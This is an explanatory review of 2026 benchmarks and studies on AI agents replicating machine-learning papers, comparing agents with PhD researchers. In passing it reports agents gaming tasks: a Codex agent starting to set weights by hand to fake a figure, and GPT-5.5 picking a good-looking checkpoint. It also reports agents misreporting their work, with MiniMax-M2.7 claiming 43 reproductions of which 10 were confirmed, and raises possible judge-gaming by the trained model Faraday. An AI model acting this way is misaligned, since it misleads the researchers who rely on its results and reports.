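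This affects the comparison with DeepCode. The 20% error rate is hypothetical, but o3-mini's F1 of 0.72 on code requirements means it made many mistakes. If it failed 20% of correct code and passed 20% of incorrect code, DeepCode's 73.5% would correspond to a true share of about 89%, close to the scores of the best models in 2026. There is some evidence against such a high error rate. o3-mini gave DeepCode 98% in one run on the paper about neural networks that solve differential equations, so it can't have failed a fifth of the correct code there. Still, a change of judge could easily account for Opus 4.8's 7-point lead over DeepCode, and perhaps for much of Qwen3.8-Max's 20-point lead.

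But greater accuracy can't explain the rise since April 2025. With the same invented error rates, o1's true share would be 39%, lower than its reported score, and the improvement since then would be larger than reported.

The rise is probably not due to a much more lenient judge. The judge, Opus 4.6, gave Qwen3.7-Max only 64.8%, so it does not pass nearly everything. If it were lenient enough to give work of o1's quality 93%, Qwen3.7-Max would have to be far worse than o1 at this task, which is unlikely because Qwen3.7-Max is newer and did well on other coding tests. Opus 4.6 also shows no obvious bias toward Anthropic's models, which came third and fourth out of five.

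The direct test would be to have Opus 4.6 regrade the 2025 submissions or o3-mini grade the new ones, but Qwen reports neither. Qwen also doesn't report how often Opus 4.6 agrees with human graders on PaperBench's code requirements, so Opus 4.6's error rate on this task is unknown.

### Code and rubrics online

The models of 2026 may also have been trained on the papers' original code, most of which has been public since about 2024. But Starace and colleagues noted that this code often doesn't cover the whole paper, so memorizing it would probably not be enough to score 93%.

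The rubrics could be a bigger problem. They are also public, and they list the exact criteria the judge uses, down to details such as the number of bins for a reward. A model that had learned them could identify which of a paper's many details earn credit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 came out before PaperBench, so they could not have learned its rubrics, but all the models in Qwen's table could have.

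The published scores offer only indirect evidence of how much this exposure matters. Qwen3.7-Max is also recent enough that its training data could include the code and rubrics, yet it scored 28 points lower than its successor. Exposure alone therefore doesn't produce a score near 90%, although a stronger model may have memorized more of its training data. The result for DeepCode's lookup of related code is also ambiguous. Li and colleagues think the lookup didn't help Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the model had already learned the usual ways to implement such methods, but it could also have memorized the code for these particular papers. Distinguishing these explanations requires papers that came out after the model was trained.

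## 2026: results on newer papers

In 2026 tests on newer papers, agents usually failed to reproduce the published results. In RECLAIM, the best agent reproduced one chosen result for 41% of the papers whose authors had released code, data and trained weights. For papers without released code, the best rate was 15%. RECLAIM tested no models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so the strongest agents of the time might have done better.

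### Why researchers needed newer papers

By 2026, PaperBench's papers were old enough that a new model could have learned from their code, their published results, and later papers that explain details the originals leave out. Researchers call this contamination. Blocking the original repositories during the test doesn't remove what the model learned in training. A high score then reflects a mixture of skill and memory, and outsiders can't tell how much of each because developers seldom disclose their training data. CORE-Bench, which agents had solved by the end of 2025, has the same problem.

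In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) asked agents to replicate figures from papers published between 1990 and 2026. Every agent scored lower on the more recent papers. They suggest this may be because newer papers appear less often in training data, and because their experiments use more computing power, which makes them harder to scale down. The results don't separate these two effects.

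Models are less likely to have seen the code for newer papers, but only until the next models come out. RECLAIM uses papers from NeurIPS 2025, and all four models it tested are more recent, so they may have seen any code released with those papers. Salunkhe and colleagues therefore designed RECLAIM so that others can rebuild it every year from new conference papers. A language model reads and sorts the candidate papers, and people check only the ones it selects.

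### How RECLAIM works

Salunkhe and colleagues sampled 1,000 papers and found 620 eligible. They chose 100 of these and checked each one by hand. The Run group has 34 papers, and the Retrain and Reimplement groups have 33 each. They left out papers that depend on a paid model API or need more than 96 H100-hours (for example, eight H100 GPUs for 12 hours). They also favored papers that need less compute within each compute range, so the experiments are probably smaller than is typical for the conference.

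Each paper's target, the one result to reproduce, comes from the cheapest experiment that still supports the paper's central claim.

One of the papers introduces SharpZO, a two-stage method for adapting models that connect images and text. Training normally requires a backward pass through the network to work out how each weight should change, but SharpZO uses only forward passes, in which the model processes an input and produces an output. The paper claims that SharpZO improves forward-only tuning. The replication target is 79.42% accuracy on the test images of EuroSAT, a satellite image dataset, using one version of the model CLIP and 16 labeled examples per class.

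An attempt at this paper goes as follows:

1. The agent receives the paper's source text, its supplement, links to anything the authors released, and the target. It does not receive the configuration, so it has to work out from the paper which version of CLIP and how many examples belong to the 79.42%.
2. It sets up the software and runs the tuning. It has a fixed grant of GPU time and decides for itself how many GPUs to request and for how long.
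3. It measures the accuracy on the test set and writes a report on what it ran, what it measured, and whether it thinks the result reproduced.
4. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 5, audits the run. It reads the logs, the saved outputs and the transcript, and treats the agent's report as a list of unverified claims.

The auditor can write its own scripts to recompute an accuracy from saved predictions, but it does not rerun the experiment. It scores each run from 0 to 10, counting 8 or more as a reproduction and 6 or 7 as a partial result. In the SharpZO example, an agent that tuned the right model on the right data but got a result outside the tolerance could still get partial credit.

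### RECLAIM's results

Salunkhe and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, MiniMax-M2.7 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 once on each paper, all with the same simple scaffold. The auditor confirmed 73 reproductions in 400 attempts, or 18%. The table shows the best agent in each group.

| What the authors released | Papers | Best agent | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights (Run) | 34 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14 (41%) |
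| Code and data, no weights (Retrain) | 33 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9 (27%) |
| No code (Reimplement) | 33 | Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 (15%) |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced 14 papers in the Run group, nine in the Retrain group, where only the weights are missing, and four in the Reimplement group, where the code is missing. The drop from 14 to four is too large to be chance, but the drop from 14 to nine could be. For each of the other three models, the success rates in the Run and Retrain groups differed by at most nine percentage points. All four agents did worst without code, succeeding in 13 of 132 attempts (10%) combined. RECLAIM therefore shows that missing code makes reproduction much harder, at least for its strongest agent, but it provides much weaker evidence that missing weights do.

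RECLAIM has about equal numbers of papers in the three groups, but the groups differ in size at NeurIPS 2025. Weighting DeepSeek-V4-Flash's three rates by those sizes gives an overall rate of about 30%. The rate for the full conference would probably be lower, because RECLAIM leaves out the most expensive experiments.

The agents differed more in how many papers they reproduced at least partially than in how many they reproduced fully. Of the 33 papers in the Retrain group, Muse Spark 1.2 got at least a partial result on 23, DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 22 and MiniMax-M2.7 on nine, but each agent fully reproduced only five to nine. The better agents often built a mostly correct experiment but didn't reach the published number.

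### Why the attempts failed

After the audit, a language model read the transcripts and gave most runs a label for their main outcome:

| Main outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Ran a faithful experiment, but the result was outside the tolerance | 76 |
| Reproduced the result | 72 |
| Wrote the method without checking any part against the paper's numbers | 63 |
| Ran the wrong experiment | 46 |
| Measured the wrong released model or file | 38 |
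| Failed before producing any number | 31 |
| Could not install or build the software | 24 |
| Never launched an experiment | 13 |
| Reported a number that came with the release | 9 |
| No label | 28 |

The table has 72 reproductions instead of 73 because one successful run has the label for measuring the wrong file.

The most common mistake, made in 63 runs, was to write the method and never check it. Of these runs, 38 were on papers without released code. When successful agents had to rebuild part of a method, they compared it with a number in the paper before using GPU time on the full experiment. Successful runs were also more likely to use the authors' own main script (58 of 73, compared with 160 of the 299 failed runs with a label). This is partly because the script is available only if the authors released their code, which makes the task easier anyway.

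In the 76 runs that missed the tolerance, the agent may have made a subtle mistake, but random variation, different hardware or an error in the paper could also explain the gap. RECLAIM can't separate these causes because nobody tried to reproduce the same papers by hand on the same machines.

Some of the papers were probably at fault. For seven of them, a released configuration file or model description gives a different setting from the paper. *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, by Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, reports that such differences are common at the conference. They used an agent to compare 100 randomly chosen papers with their code. The agent found 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers with available code, mostly missing code and differences between the described and actual method. Machine learning researchers checked 120 of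 these findings and judged only 1.7% incorrect. A careful human would therefore also miss some of RECLAIM's targets, although many discrepancies may not affect the one number that RECLAIM tests.

The cluster's ARM processors also caused some of the software failures. MiniMax-M2.7 failed to build the software for eight papers in the Run group, five of them because a package had no ready-made version for ARM. DeepSeek-V4-Flash ran into the same problem. It built the missing package from source for one paper, but for another it wrote an unverified replacement, and the auditor disqualified the run.

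### Unused budgets and the cost per success

Failed attempts used an average of 29% of their GPU budget, so most agents gave up or declared themselves finished long before it ran out. On the 12 papers with the largest budgets, agents made 48 attempts, used 6% of the available GPU time, and succeeded once. Larger budgets alone would not have helped much. Many models also stopped early on PaperBench in 2025.

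The 396 runs that started cost $4,835 in total, or about $12 each. GPU time made up 78% of the total. The cost per successful reproduction was $66 across 73 successes, excluding the cost of grading.

The agents' own verdicts were unreliable, so anyone paying for such runs would also need another way to identify the successes. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 reproductions, but the auditor confirmed only ten. DeepSeek-V4-Flash undercounted, reporting 19 when the auditor confirmed 27.

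### How RECLAIM relates to the best models

Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, so their results don't show what the best agents of September 2026 could do. The simple scaffold may have lowered the scores further, since some models did much better on CORE-Bench with coding agents than with simpler scaffolds. Each agent attempted each paper only once, so a lead of a few papers means little, and Muse Spark 1.2 led DeepSeek-V4-Flash by only one paper among those without code.

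UniPat AI's *PaperBenchX* (2026) does include leading models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but most of its 93 papers are from fields other than machine learning, including antenna design, chemistry and materials science. A paper counts as fully reproduced if an agent earns more than 90% of the credit on a detailed rubric. The best of ten agents fully reproduced 13 papers (14%), and 71 were not fully reproduced by any agent. The highest average score was 59%. These results show that even the strongest models often made substantial progress on a paper without completing it. The 14% is not an estimate of how these models would do on RECLAIM, because the papers are from different fields, the agents had to use specialized simulation software, and meeting the 90% threshold may be harder than matching one number.

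### SA-Bench: checking code against the paper's details

*SA-Bench* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tests only whether the code an agent writes matches what the paper describes. It splits 30 papers from three 2025 conferences into 1,491 small claims. One claim about an image generator, for example, specifies training for 350 epochs in batches of 768 images. A judge, GPT-5.5, reads the code without running it and gives each claim 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The score for a paper is the average over its claims.

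The tests used BasicAgent, PaperCoder and OpenHands, a general programming scaffold in which the model runs its code and reacts to errors.

| Model | BasicAgent | PaperCoder | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.272 | 0.301 | 0.277 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.268 | 0.241 | 0.282 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.150 | 0.256 | 0.243 |
| GPT-4o | 0.081 | 0.197 | 0.082 |

The best score on SA-Bench, 0.301, is far below the 80% to 93% that the leading models of 2026 reached on PaperBench Code-Dev. The models in SA-Bench are weaker and may have had much less time, so the gap does not show that the high PaperBench scores came from memorized code. In a pilot study with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Hu and colleagues ended each run after 80 steps or 15 minutes, while the models in the PaperBench comparison had up to 12 hours. If the main SA-Bench test had limits similar to the pilot's, the agents could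 hardly have implemented a whole paper. SA-Bench's claims may also be stricter about details than PaperBench's rubrics.

SA-Bench gives more detail on how code goes wrong. The judge gave 39% of the claims a score of zero. In 41% of these, the repository contained code with the right names that did something else, and in 16% it contained only a placeholder. The 41% and 16% figures are rough because they come from a keyword search of the judge's explanations. The scores are more reliable, since a manual check of 200 of them agreed with the judge about 87% of the time.

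Code with the right names but the wrong contents can run without errors, so OpenHands won't catch a wrong formula by running the code and fixing crashes. This may be why it helped Claude, DeepSeek and GPT-4o so little.

### Replica: replicating figures in an hour

Falck and colleagues at the AI lab Inherent created Replica, a set of 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers, to train a model to replicate papers and to test existing models. In each task, the agent receives a paper with one results figure blacked out and has to produce that figure by running experiments. It has 60 minutes, internet access and one-seventh of an H200 GPU.

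Few of the original experiments fit within these limits, so agents are told to produce the most faithful smaller version where necessary. A good attempt might train a smaller network on less data and still reproduce the effect the figure shows. Replica differs greatly from RECLAIM, where the agent has an adequate GPU budget and must match a fixed number.

Claude Opus 4.7 writes a separate rubric for each task without seeing the original figure. GPT-5.5, running in Codex, then acts as the judge. It has ten minutes to inspect the code, the record of the attempt and the original figure, and can rerun the agent's code. It scores five things from 0 to 1 and averages them:

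- how closely the new figure resembles the original
- how well the results support the paper's claim
- whether the experiment tests what the paper describes
- how well the agent used its computing budget
- whether it followed the instructions and avoided cheating

To check the judge, Falck and colleagues had 20 researchers, each with a PhD or pursuing one, rank attempts at the same task from best to worst. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Agreement was 0.19 between the judge and the researchers and 0.30 between two researchers. If there are no ties, two rankings put a share $(1+\tau)/2$ of pairs of attempts in the same order, so the judge agreed with a researcher on about 60% of pairs and two researchers agreed on 65%.

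Agreement was weak, though higher than the 0.15 for a simpler judge without task-specific rubrics. The study used tasks on which the two judges disagreed most, so agreement on ordinary tasks may be higher. The judge was fairly consistent, with a τ of 0.66 between two of its own rankings. Consistency matters for training because a model can't learn from random scores.

### How Faraday learned to direct a coding agent

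The trained model, Faraday, started as Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. It works in a simple scaffold with a command shell and tools for reading and editing files. It can also use the shell to give Codex a job with a deadline and read what Codex did. Faraday decides which experiments to run, and the much larger model in Codex can write the code.

Training used a modified form of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same task. Each training step used eight attempts at each of ten tasks. The judge scored each attempt three times, and the average score was the attempt's reward. The model then became more likely to make the choices found in the better attempts at each task and less likely to make those in the worse ones.

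An attempt can have many turns, and a good attempt may include bad decisions. The judge therefore also gave each turn $k$ a weight $u_k$ for its contribution to the outcome. If turn $k$ has $n_k$ tokens, the weights satisfy

$$\sum_k u_k n_k = \sum_k n_k$$

so they shift credit between turns without changing the total. Suppose a successful attempt has two turns of 100 tokens each. In the first, the model picks the right experiment, and in the second it tidies up files. With weights of 1.5 and 0.5, each token in the first turn influences the training three times as much as each token in the second, but the total is still 200.

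Falck and colleagues ran Codex with the cheaper GPT-5.4 mini for most of the training, then switched to GPT-5.5 for the last stage and the tests.

### Faraday against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5

Falck and colleagues compared Faraday with Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex. All three had the same one-hour limit and the same GPU, and each made eight attempts per task.

| Tasks | Faraday beat both other agents on |
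|---|---|
| 242 from machine learning papers, used in training | 73% of tasks |
| 68 from papers that apply AI to science, not used in training | 60% of tasks |

Faraday had trained on 242 of the tasks, so the other 68 give a more meaningful comparison. On those, its average score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's. The main evidence for Faraday's performance on unfamiliar papers comes from fields such as chemistry and materials science. A test on new papers from core machine learning would show more directly how much the training helps with the kind of papers that PaperBench and RECLAIM cover.

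The gain came from the training. Before training, the same Qwen model in the same scaffold scored lowest of all the agents, even though it could call Codex too. Claude Opus 4.8 also rewrote the prompt for GPT-5.5 over 24 rounds, using the judge's feedback, but the scores hardly changed.

One task illustrates what Faraday may have learned from its training. The task was to replicate a 2002 paper in which small recurrent networks were trained to produce a regular on-off signal. At first, both Faraday and GPT-5.5 failed to train the networks. The Codex agent working for Faraday then started to set the weights by hand, which would have produced the right figure without testing anything. Faraday stopped it and found training settings that worked. GPT-5.5, working alone, used starting values and extra training objectives that pushed the network toward the signal, then chose a checkpoint that looked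 good. This example is not typical, because it comes from the attempts where Faraday had its largest leads.

Faraday was trained on this judge's scores and then tested with the same judge, so some of its lead could come from learning what the judge scores highly. To check this, Falck and colleagues asked people to compare 41 of Faraday's attempts with those of the other two agents, and they preferred Faraday's in 29. But the judge had given Faraday a large lead in all 41, so the result supports the judge's scores only when the lead is large. The average margins of 6% and 8% still depend on the judge alone.

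Evidence on larger experiments is limited. Faraday and Claude Opus 4.8 had enough resources to run experiments closer to the original scale for eight figures, and Faraday did better than Opus on five of them. Faraday also failed on several papers whose results Falck and colleagues consider sound, so its failure to replicate a paper is not evidence against that paper.

### The ICML 2026 reproduction challenge

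The largest effort of 2026 was a public competition to reproduce papers from ICML 2026. The research website alphaXiv and Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, ran it from July 15 to August 2. The papers were probably too new for most models to have seen during training, although some had been online as preprints for months.

According to Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026), each volunteer picked a paper, gave it to their own coding agent, and published a logbook of the experiments and results. The first 750 applicants each received $20 in GPU credits. Participants could guide their agents as much as they liked, and one of the prizes was for the best reproduction with human involvement, so the results don't measure what agents can do alone.

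Hugging Face's instructions for agents, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, required an independent attempt to reproduce each paper, even if its authors had released nothing. Agents had to run a substantial experiment for each claim if they could. If they could run only a tiny or artificial version, they had to label the result "toy" and explain why.

An automated judge checked each claim in a logbook against the logbook's evidence and marked it verified, falsified, toy or inconclusive. According to Salunkhe and colleagues, the organizers told the judge not to trust an agent's own assessment and rechecked every claimed falsification themselves.

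The results, which Abid published in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (2026), cover 1,221 participants, 6,816 logbooks and 2,226 papers:

| Result | Papers |
|---|---|
| At least one claim verified | 51% |
| Fully reproduced | 266 (12%) |
| At least one claim falsified or disputed | 23% |
| Conflicting results from different teams | 242 (11%) |

A paper needs only one verified claim to count toward the 51%, and a logbook covers about five. The other papers may still hold up, since many claims remained inconclusive because materials the agent needed had not been released or because the agent tested the claims on too small a scale. In one participant's logbook, *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, the agent tested a claim involving memory use by giving ten math problems to a commercial Claude model. The logbook calls the results "directionally consistent" with the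 claim, although this test can't show how much memory a method needs.

Verdicts also depended on what the agent chose to test. Replying to a forum post by ProCreations, who finished second, another user reconstructed the leaderboard from the public records. The user reported that one model, GLM-5.2, judged every logbook, and that 405 claims were "verified" in one logbook and "falsified" in another. One of these claims was a mathematical statement about a range of values that included 2/3. One agent tested 2/3 and found that the statement failed there. Another tested smaller values, found that it held, and dismissed a failure at 0.66 as slow convergence. The judge accepted both logbooks because each had evidence for its conclusion.

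Of the 267 claims that ProCreations' agents reported as false, 142 were marked "verified" in another participant's logbook. A verdict is therefore a judgment of one attempt, and the percentages above are a poor estimate of how many ICML results are correct. The competition's incentives also favored quantity, and the top two participants submitted 715 logbooks between them, roughly a tenth of the total.

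Even so, the agents found real errors. Abid lists a flawed theorem about robustness, code that used a different training objective from the one in the paper's theory, and an evaluation distorted by padding (filler tokens that make texts the same length). Some authors confirmed the problems and began to correct their papers. Other supposed errors were mistakes by the agents.

### A five-day replication by Qwen3.8-Max

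All of these tests gave agents limited time or computing power. Alibaba's demonstration of Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026 suggests what a strong model can do with more. Alibaba gave the model *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning*, a paper about choosing training data for language models, and no starter code. The Decoder's *Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks* (2026) reports that, according to Alibaba, the model wrote 7,600 lines of code, ran 33 GPU training jobs, and reproduced all six of the paper's main results over about five days.

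Qwen3.8-Max then tried 18 ideas of its own, and the best one beat the paper's method by 2.7 points on AIME24, a set of 30 competition math problems. That gain is less than one problem, and the best of 18 attempts will often look slightly better by luck. The replication is more impressive than the improvement because it required the kind of sustained work that RECLAIM's agents usually abandoned. But Alibaba chose this case to advertise its model, and one success doesn't show how often the model would succeed on other papers.

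## Agents compared with machine learning PhDs

On three PaperBench papers, the best attempts by people who had or were studying for a machine learning PhD scored 41.4%, compared with 26.6% for o1. Three agents from 2026 came closer, averaging 31% to 34% on the same papers. However, the human score reflects one person's work on each paper, and even these people matched few of the published results.

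### The human baseline

Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were working toward one, from universities such as Berkeley, Cambridge and Carnegie Mellon. Applicants had to pass a CV screen and a technical test. The team assigned people to the papers they felt most confident about replicating and collected three independent attempts at each of four papers.

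The participants (called "the PhDs" below) had the same papers and clarifications as the agents, and nearly the same instructions. They worked with one A10 GPU, except in four attempts when none was available and they used a faster A100. The team expected this difference to matter little because it ran all the finished scripts on an A10. The PhDs could work however they liked, including with AI assistants such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, but they could not visit the blocked websites.

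The participants worked part-time for up to four weeks. After the first week, the team graded the attempts and let only the best of the three on each paper continue. Participants recorded their hours on a timesheet, including time when their experiments ran unattended, for example overnight. So 48 recorded hours may include far fewer hours of human effort.

On one of the four papers, about adapting a model to unfamiliar data, the best attempt stopped at 24 hours, and the team left that paper out of the 48-hour average. The chart in which Starace and colleagues plot the scores names the other three:

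- *All-in-one simulation-based inference*, on estimating the unknown settings of a simulator from its output
- *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings*, on training an agent that can take on new goals without further training
- *Stay on Topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, on making a language model follow its prompt more closely

### What the PhDs achieved

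Like the agents, the PhDs earned most of their 41.4% score for code. The table compares the PhDs with o1's 36-hour runs, which have separate scores only as averages over all 20 papers.

| | Papers | Code | Execution | Results | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhDs, best of three, 48 hours | 3 | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% | 41.4% |
| o1, IterativeAgent, 36 hours | 20 | 42.4% | 7.4% | 1.4% | 26.0% |

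The PhDs wrote code for most of what the papers describe, but their scripts ran only a fifth of the required experiments by weight and matched less than a tenth of the results. Starace and colleagues estimate that replicating one of these papers takes an expert at least several days, so 48 hours was probably too short. An agent that scored 41.4% would therefore equal the PhDs' partial progress but might still be far from replicating a paper.

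The PhDs outscored o1 by the most points on code (30), but the ratio between their scores was largest on results, where the PhDs scored about six times as high. These comparisons are rough because the sets of papers differed.

### Scores over time

The team also compared how scores grew over time. It ran o1 with IterativeAgent for 36 hours, saved the agent's work every hour, and graded the versions from hours 1, 3, 6, 12 and 36. For the PhDs, it used the timesheets to find the versions they had after particular numbers of hours worked, and graded those.

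o1 was ahead at first, but its score mostly leveled off after the first hour. The PhDs' scores rose slowly at the start, perhaps because they were still reading the paper, but kept rising and passed o1's after 24 hours. The exact crossing point is uncertain because the team did not grade o1's work between hours 12 and 36.

Starace and colleagues conclude that o1 could write code quickly but could not work out how to improve its submission afterward. They note the same pattern in an earlier benchmark, RE-Bench, which gave agents and human experts the same seven machine learning engineering tasks. The agents led when time was short but fell behind when both groups had more time.

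Whether o1 or the PhDs did better depends on the time limit. With a limit of a few hours, o1 would have beaten the PhDs on these papers. The PhDs reached 41.4% in about two days, and their scores might have risen further with more time.

The paper does not specify which of o1's runs produced the 26.6%, but it was probably the 36-hour run, because o1's 12-hour runs averaged only 20.0% on these three papers. If so, o1 gained more from the extra time on these three papers than on all 20, where the gain was 1.6 points, although some of the difference could be chance.

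### Best of three, three papers and AI help

Three features of the study affect what the 15-point gap means.

The human score is the best of three attempts, while o1's appears to be an average, since the chart's error bars for o1 come from three repeats. Taking the best attempt raises any score. o1's 12-hour runs give an idea of how much:

| Paper | o1, average of three runs | o1, best of three runs |
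|---|---|---|
| Simulation-based inference | 14.8% | 22.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 31.3% | 37.3% |
| Keeping text on topic | 13.9% | 17.6% |
| Average | 20.0% | 25.6% |

If picking the best run also added 5.6 points to o1's 26.6%, the gap would shrink from about 15 points to 9. Starace and colleagues reasonably call the best-of-three figure an "expert" score, but it doesn't measure how well a typical participant would do.

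How far a typical participant would fall below 41.4% depends on how much the three attempts differed. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected best of three is

$$E[\text{best of 3}] \approx \mu + 0.85\,\sigma$$

If the standard deviation were 10 points, for instance, the typical score would be about 33%, though the true spread could be larger or smaller. The team also picked the leaders after one week, so it would have missed anyone who started slowly but would have finished first.

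The second issue is that the PhDs' score of 41.4% covers only three papers. In the 2026 runs by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.5's scores vary so much between papers that its average on three random ones would typically differ from its average on all 20 by about 9 points. The PhDs might therefore have scored well above or below 41.4% on the full benchmark. They also chose papers they felt confident about, which the agents couldn't do.

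The human score should therefore be compared only with agents' scores on the same three papers. Chen and colleagues instead compared the PhDs' 41% with the 21% that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored on all 20. This makes little difference, because Claude averaged 19.4% on the three papers.

The PhDs in the baseline could use the AI assistants available before April 2025, but Starace and colleagues do not report how much the PhDs used them. Without AI help, the PhDs might have scored lower, and o1 would have trailed them by less. With a coding agent from 2026, they would probably score much higher. An agent that scores above 41.4% today would therefore have caught up with PhDs using early tools, but it might add little to what a PhD can do with current ones.

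Despite these problems, the PhDs probably did better than o1 over two days, though the size of the gap is uncertain. Even the 9-point gap is substantial, and o1's progress had slowed while the PhDs were still improving.

### The agents of 2026 on the same papers

Chen and colleagues published a score for every paper, so newer agents can be compared with the PhDs. The table covers GPT-5.5 in Codex and both versions of AiScientist, their purpose-built scaffold.

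| Paper | Codex, GPT-5.5 | AiScientist, Gemini-3-Flash | AiScientist, GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation-based inference | 52.93% | 46.29% | 49.47% |
| Reinforcement learning | 14.06% | 35.21% | 28.98% |
| Keeping text on topic | 32.31% | 20.13% | 14.81% |
| Average | 33.10% | 33.88% | 31.09% |

Codex's average score is (52.93 + 14.06 + 32.31) / 3 = 33.10%. All three agents scored higher than o1's 26.6%, but the best of them still scored 7.5 points lower than the PhDs.

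The two sets of scores come from different conditions:

| | PhDs | Agents of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | o3-mini | GPT-5.4 |
| GPU while working | one A10 (an A100 in four attempts) | one H20 |
| Time | 48 recorded hours | up to 24 hours |
| Score used | best of three attempts | apparently a single attempt |

The shorter time limit and single attempt put the agents at a disadvantage, but the larger GPU should help them. The new judge could favor either side.

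Chance could also explain some of the 7.5-point shortfall. If these agents' scores vary from run to run as much as o1's did, the average of single attempts at three papers has a standard error of nearly 4 points. The shortfall is only about twice that, before counting any uncertainty in the human score.

Taking the highest score in each row of the first table gives the agents a rough best-of-three score. The average is (52.93 + 35.21 + 32.31) / 3 = 40.15%, just below the PhDs' 41.4%. This combines three different systems and selects the best scores after the results are known, so it isn't the score of any real agent. But it suggests that much of the remaining gap comes from comparing the agents' single attempts with the PhDs' best of three.

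The agents are also far cheaper. Codex with GPT-5.5 cost an average of $33 per paper, the same as about 20 minutes of an expert's time at the $100 an hour that Starace and colleagues assumed for human graders. Three attempts would cost about $100, plus the cost of identifying the best one.

GPT-5.5 is no longer among the strongest models, and its successors may well have passed 41.4%. Confirming this would require full runs of the newer models on the same three papers, preferably graded by both judges.

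Agents have scored higher than the PhDs on code alone. DeepCode, from Li and colleagues, beat them by about 4 points. *DeepRepro* (2026) describes a later system for writing code from papers, which had code-only scores of 76.6%, 74.3% and 77.8% on these three papers, an average of 76.2% compared with the PhDs' 72.4%. The system takes about an hour to an hour and a half per paper. Qwen3.8-Max averaged 93% over all 20 papers, so it very likely also beat 72.4% on these three. The PhDs had a harder task, though, because they also had to run the experiments.

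These newer comparisons reuse the PhDs' 2025 scores as their human reference. The timed trial by Nadgir and colleagues involved new human participants, but they reran released code, and the trial measured how much time an agent saved them.

### Raff's record: 162 of 255 papers

People also fail to replicate many papers, even with much more time. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Raff in which 162 of 255 papers (64%) were reproduced without the authors' code.

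Raff's figure is a share of papers, while the PhDs' 41.4% is a replication score, so comparing the two does not show that Raff's effort went better. The PhDs matched so few results that none of their three attempts may have counted as a success by Raff's measure.

RECLAIM is somewhat closer to Raff's study because it also gives a verdict on each paper. Its best agent reproduced 15% of the papers that had no released code, less than a quarter of Raff's rate. The gap could reflect a real human advantage, but RECLAIM allowed only one attempt per paper and left out the leading models. The papers Raff attempted had also all appeared by 2019, when experiments generally needed less computing power than in 2025. A fair comparison would need people to attempt RECLAIM's papers under the same rules.

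The 93 failures suggest that a patient human working from the text of ordinary papers would fall well short of 100%, so agents should not be expected to reach it either. Salunkhe and colleagues cite other studies that attribute replication failures to missing code, missing data and vague descriptions of experiments. PaperBench avoids much of this problem by using papers with enough detail and adding clarifications from their authors. In principle, a good enough agent could score close to 100% on PaperBench even if it could replicate only two-thirds of ordinary papers.

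### FrontierCS 2: beating the authors' code

*FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, October 2026) compares agents with a different human standard, the code that researchers published with their papers. The team, led from UC Berkeley, deletes a paper's main contribution from its code and asks an agent to write a replacement that outperforms the original. The benchmark has 48 tasks in 13 areas of computer science, including machine learning systems, databases, security and robotics. One task is an original cryptography challenge that is not based on a paper.

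One task comes from SVG-EAR, a method for making video generation faster. The steps are:

1. Mang and colleagues remove the class that implements the method and three of its routines, but leave the rest of the code in place, including the lines that call the missing functions.
2. The agent has five hours to write the missing parts. It can edit only the files that held them, and has no internet access, so it can't download the original.
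3. It can submit a version at any time. A separate judging program returns a score on a set of development tests and reports how many of them meet each target.
4. The agent picks one version as final, and the judging program runs it on further tests that the agent has never seen.
5. To pass, the new code must take at most 0.96 times as long as the authors' code, and three measures of image quality must stay close to the original values, on every test.

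Each of 12 agents tried each task once. Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code did best, passing 28 of the 48 tasks (58%). There were 16 tasks that no agent passed. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the leaderboard has since grown to 20 models and that Gemini 4 Carbon has 26 passes. With one attempt per task, the two-task difference between Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 doesn't show which model is better.

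Most submissions that beat the authors' code on the overall score still failed under the strict pass rule because they missed a target on some measure or test. Faisal reports that on one task, Opus 5.5 had the highest overall score but failed on two of 24 test articles.

Beating the authors' code is a different task from replicating a paper, and in some ways an easier one. The agent starts with a working codebase that lacks only the central method, and it gets a score whenever it submits a new version. A PaperBench agent starts with an empty repository, has to build every experiment, and never learns how the judge would grade its work.

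In another way it is harder, because a perfect replication can fail. In the SVG-EAR task, an exact copy of the deleted code would run at about 1.00 times the authors' time, which misses the target of 0.96, so the agent has to improve on the original code.

That improvement need not closely resemble the paper's method. One task concerns private information retrieval, which lets someone look up a database entry without revealing to the server which entry it was. In the paper's version, each reply includes one correction value for every group of entries. The user needs only one of these values, but requesting it would reveal the previous lookup. Muse Wonder 1.0 replaced the list with two checksums, from which the user can work out the needed value. According to Faisal, this made each lookup 27% smaller. The submission passed, but it would have failed as a replication because it changes the paper's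 method.

A pass also provides little evidence about whether the paper's claims are true, because Mang and colleagues measure the new code against the old code on the judge's machines and don't require the agent to match any published number.

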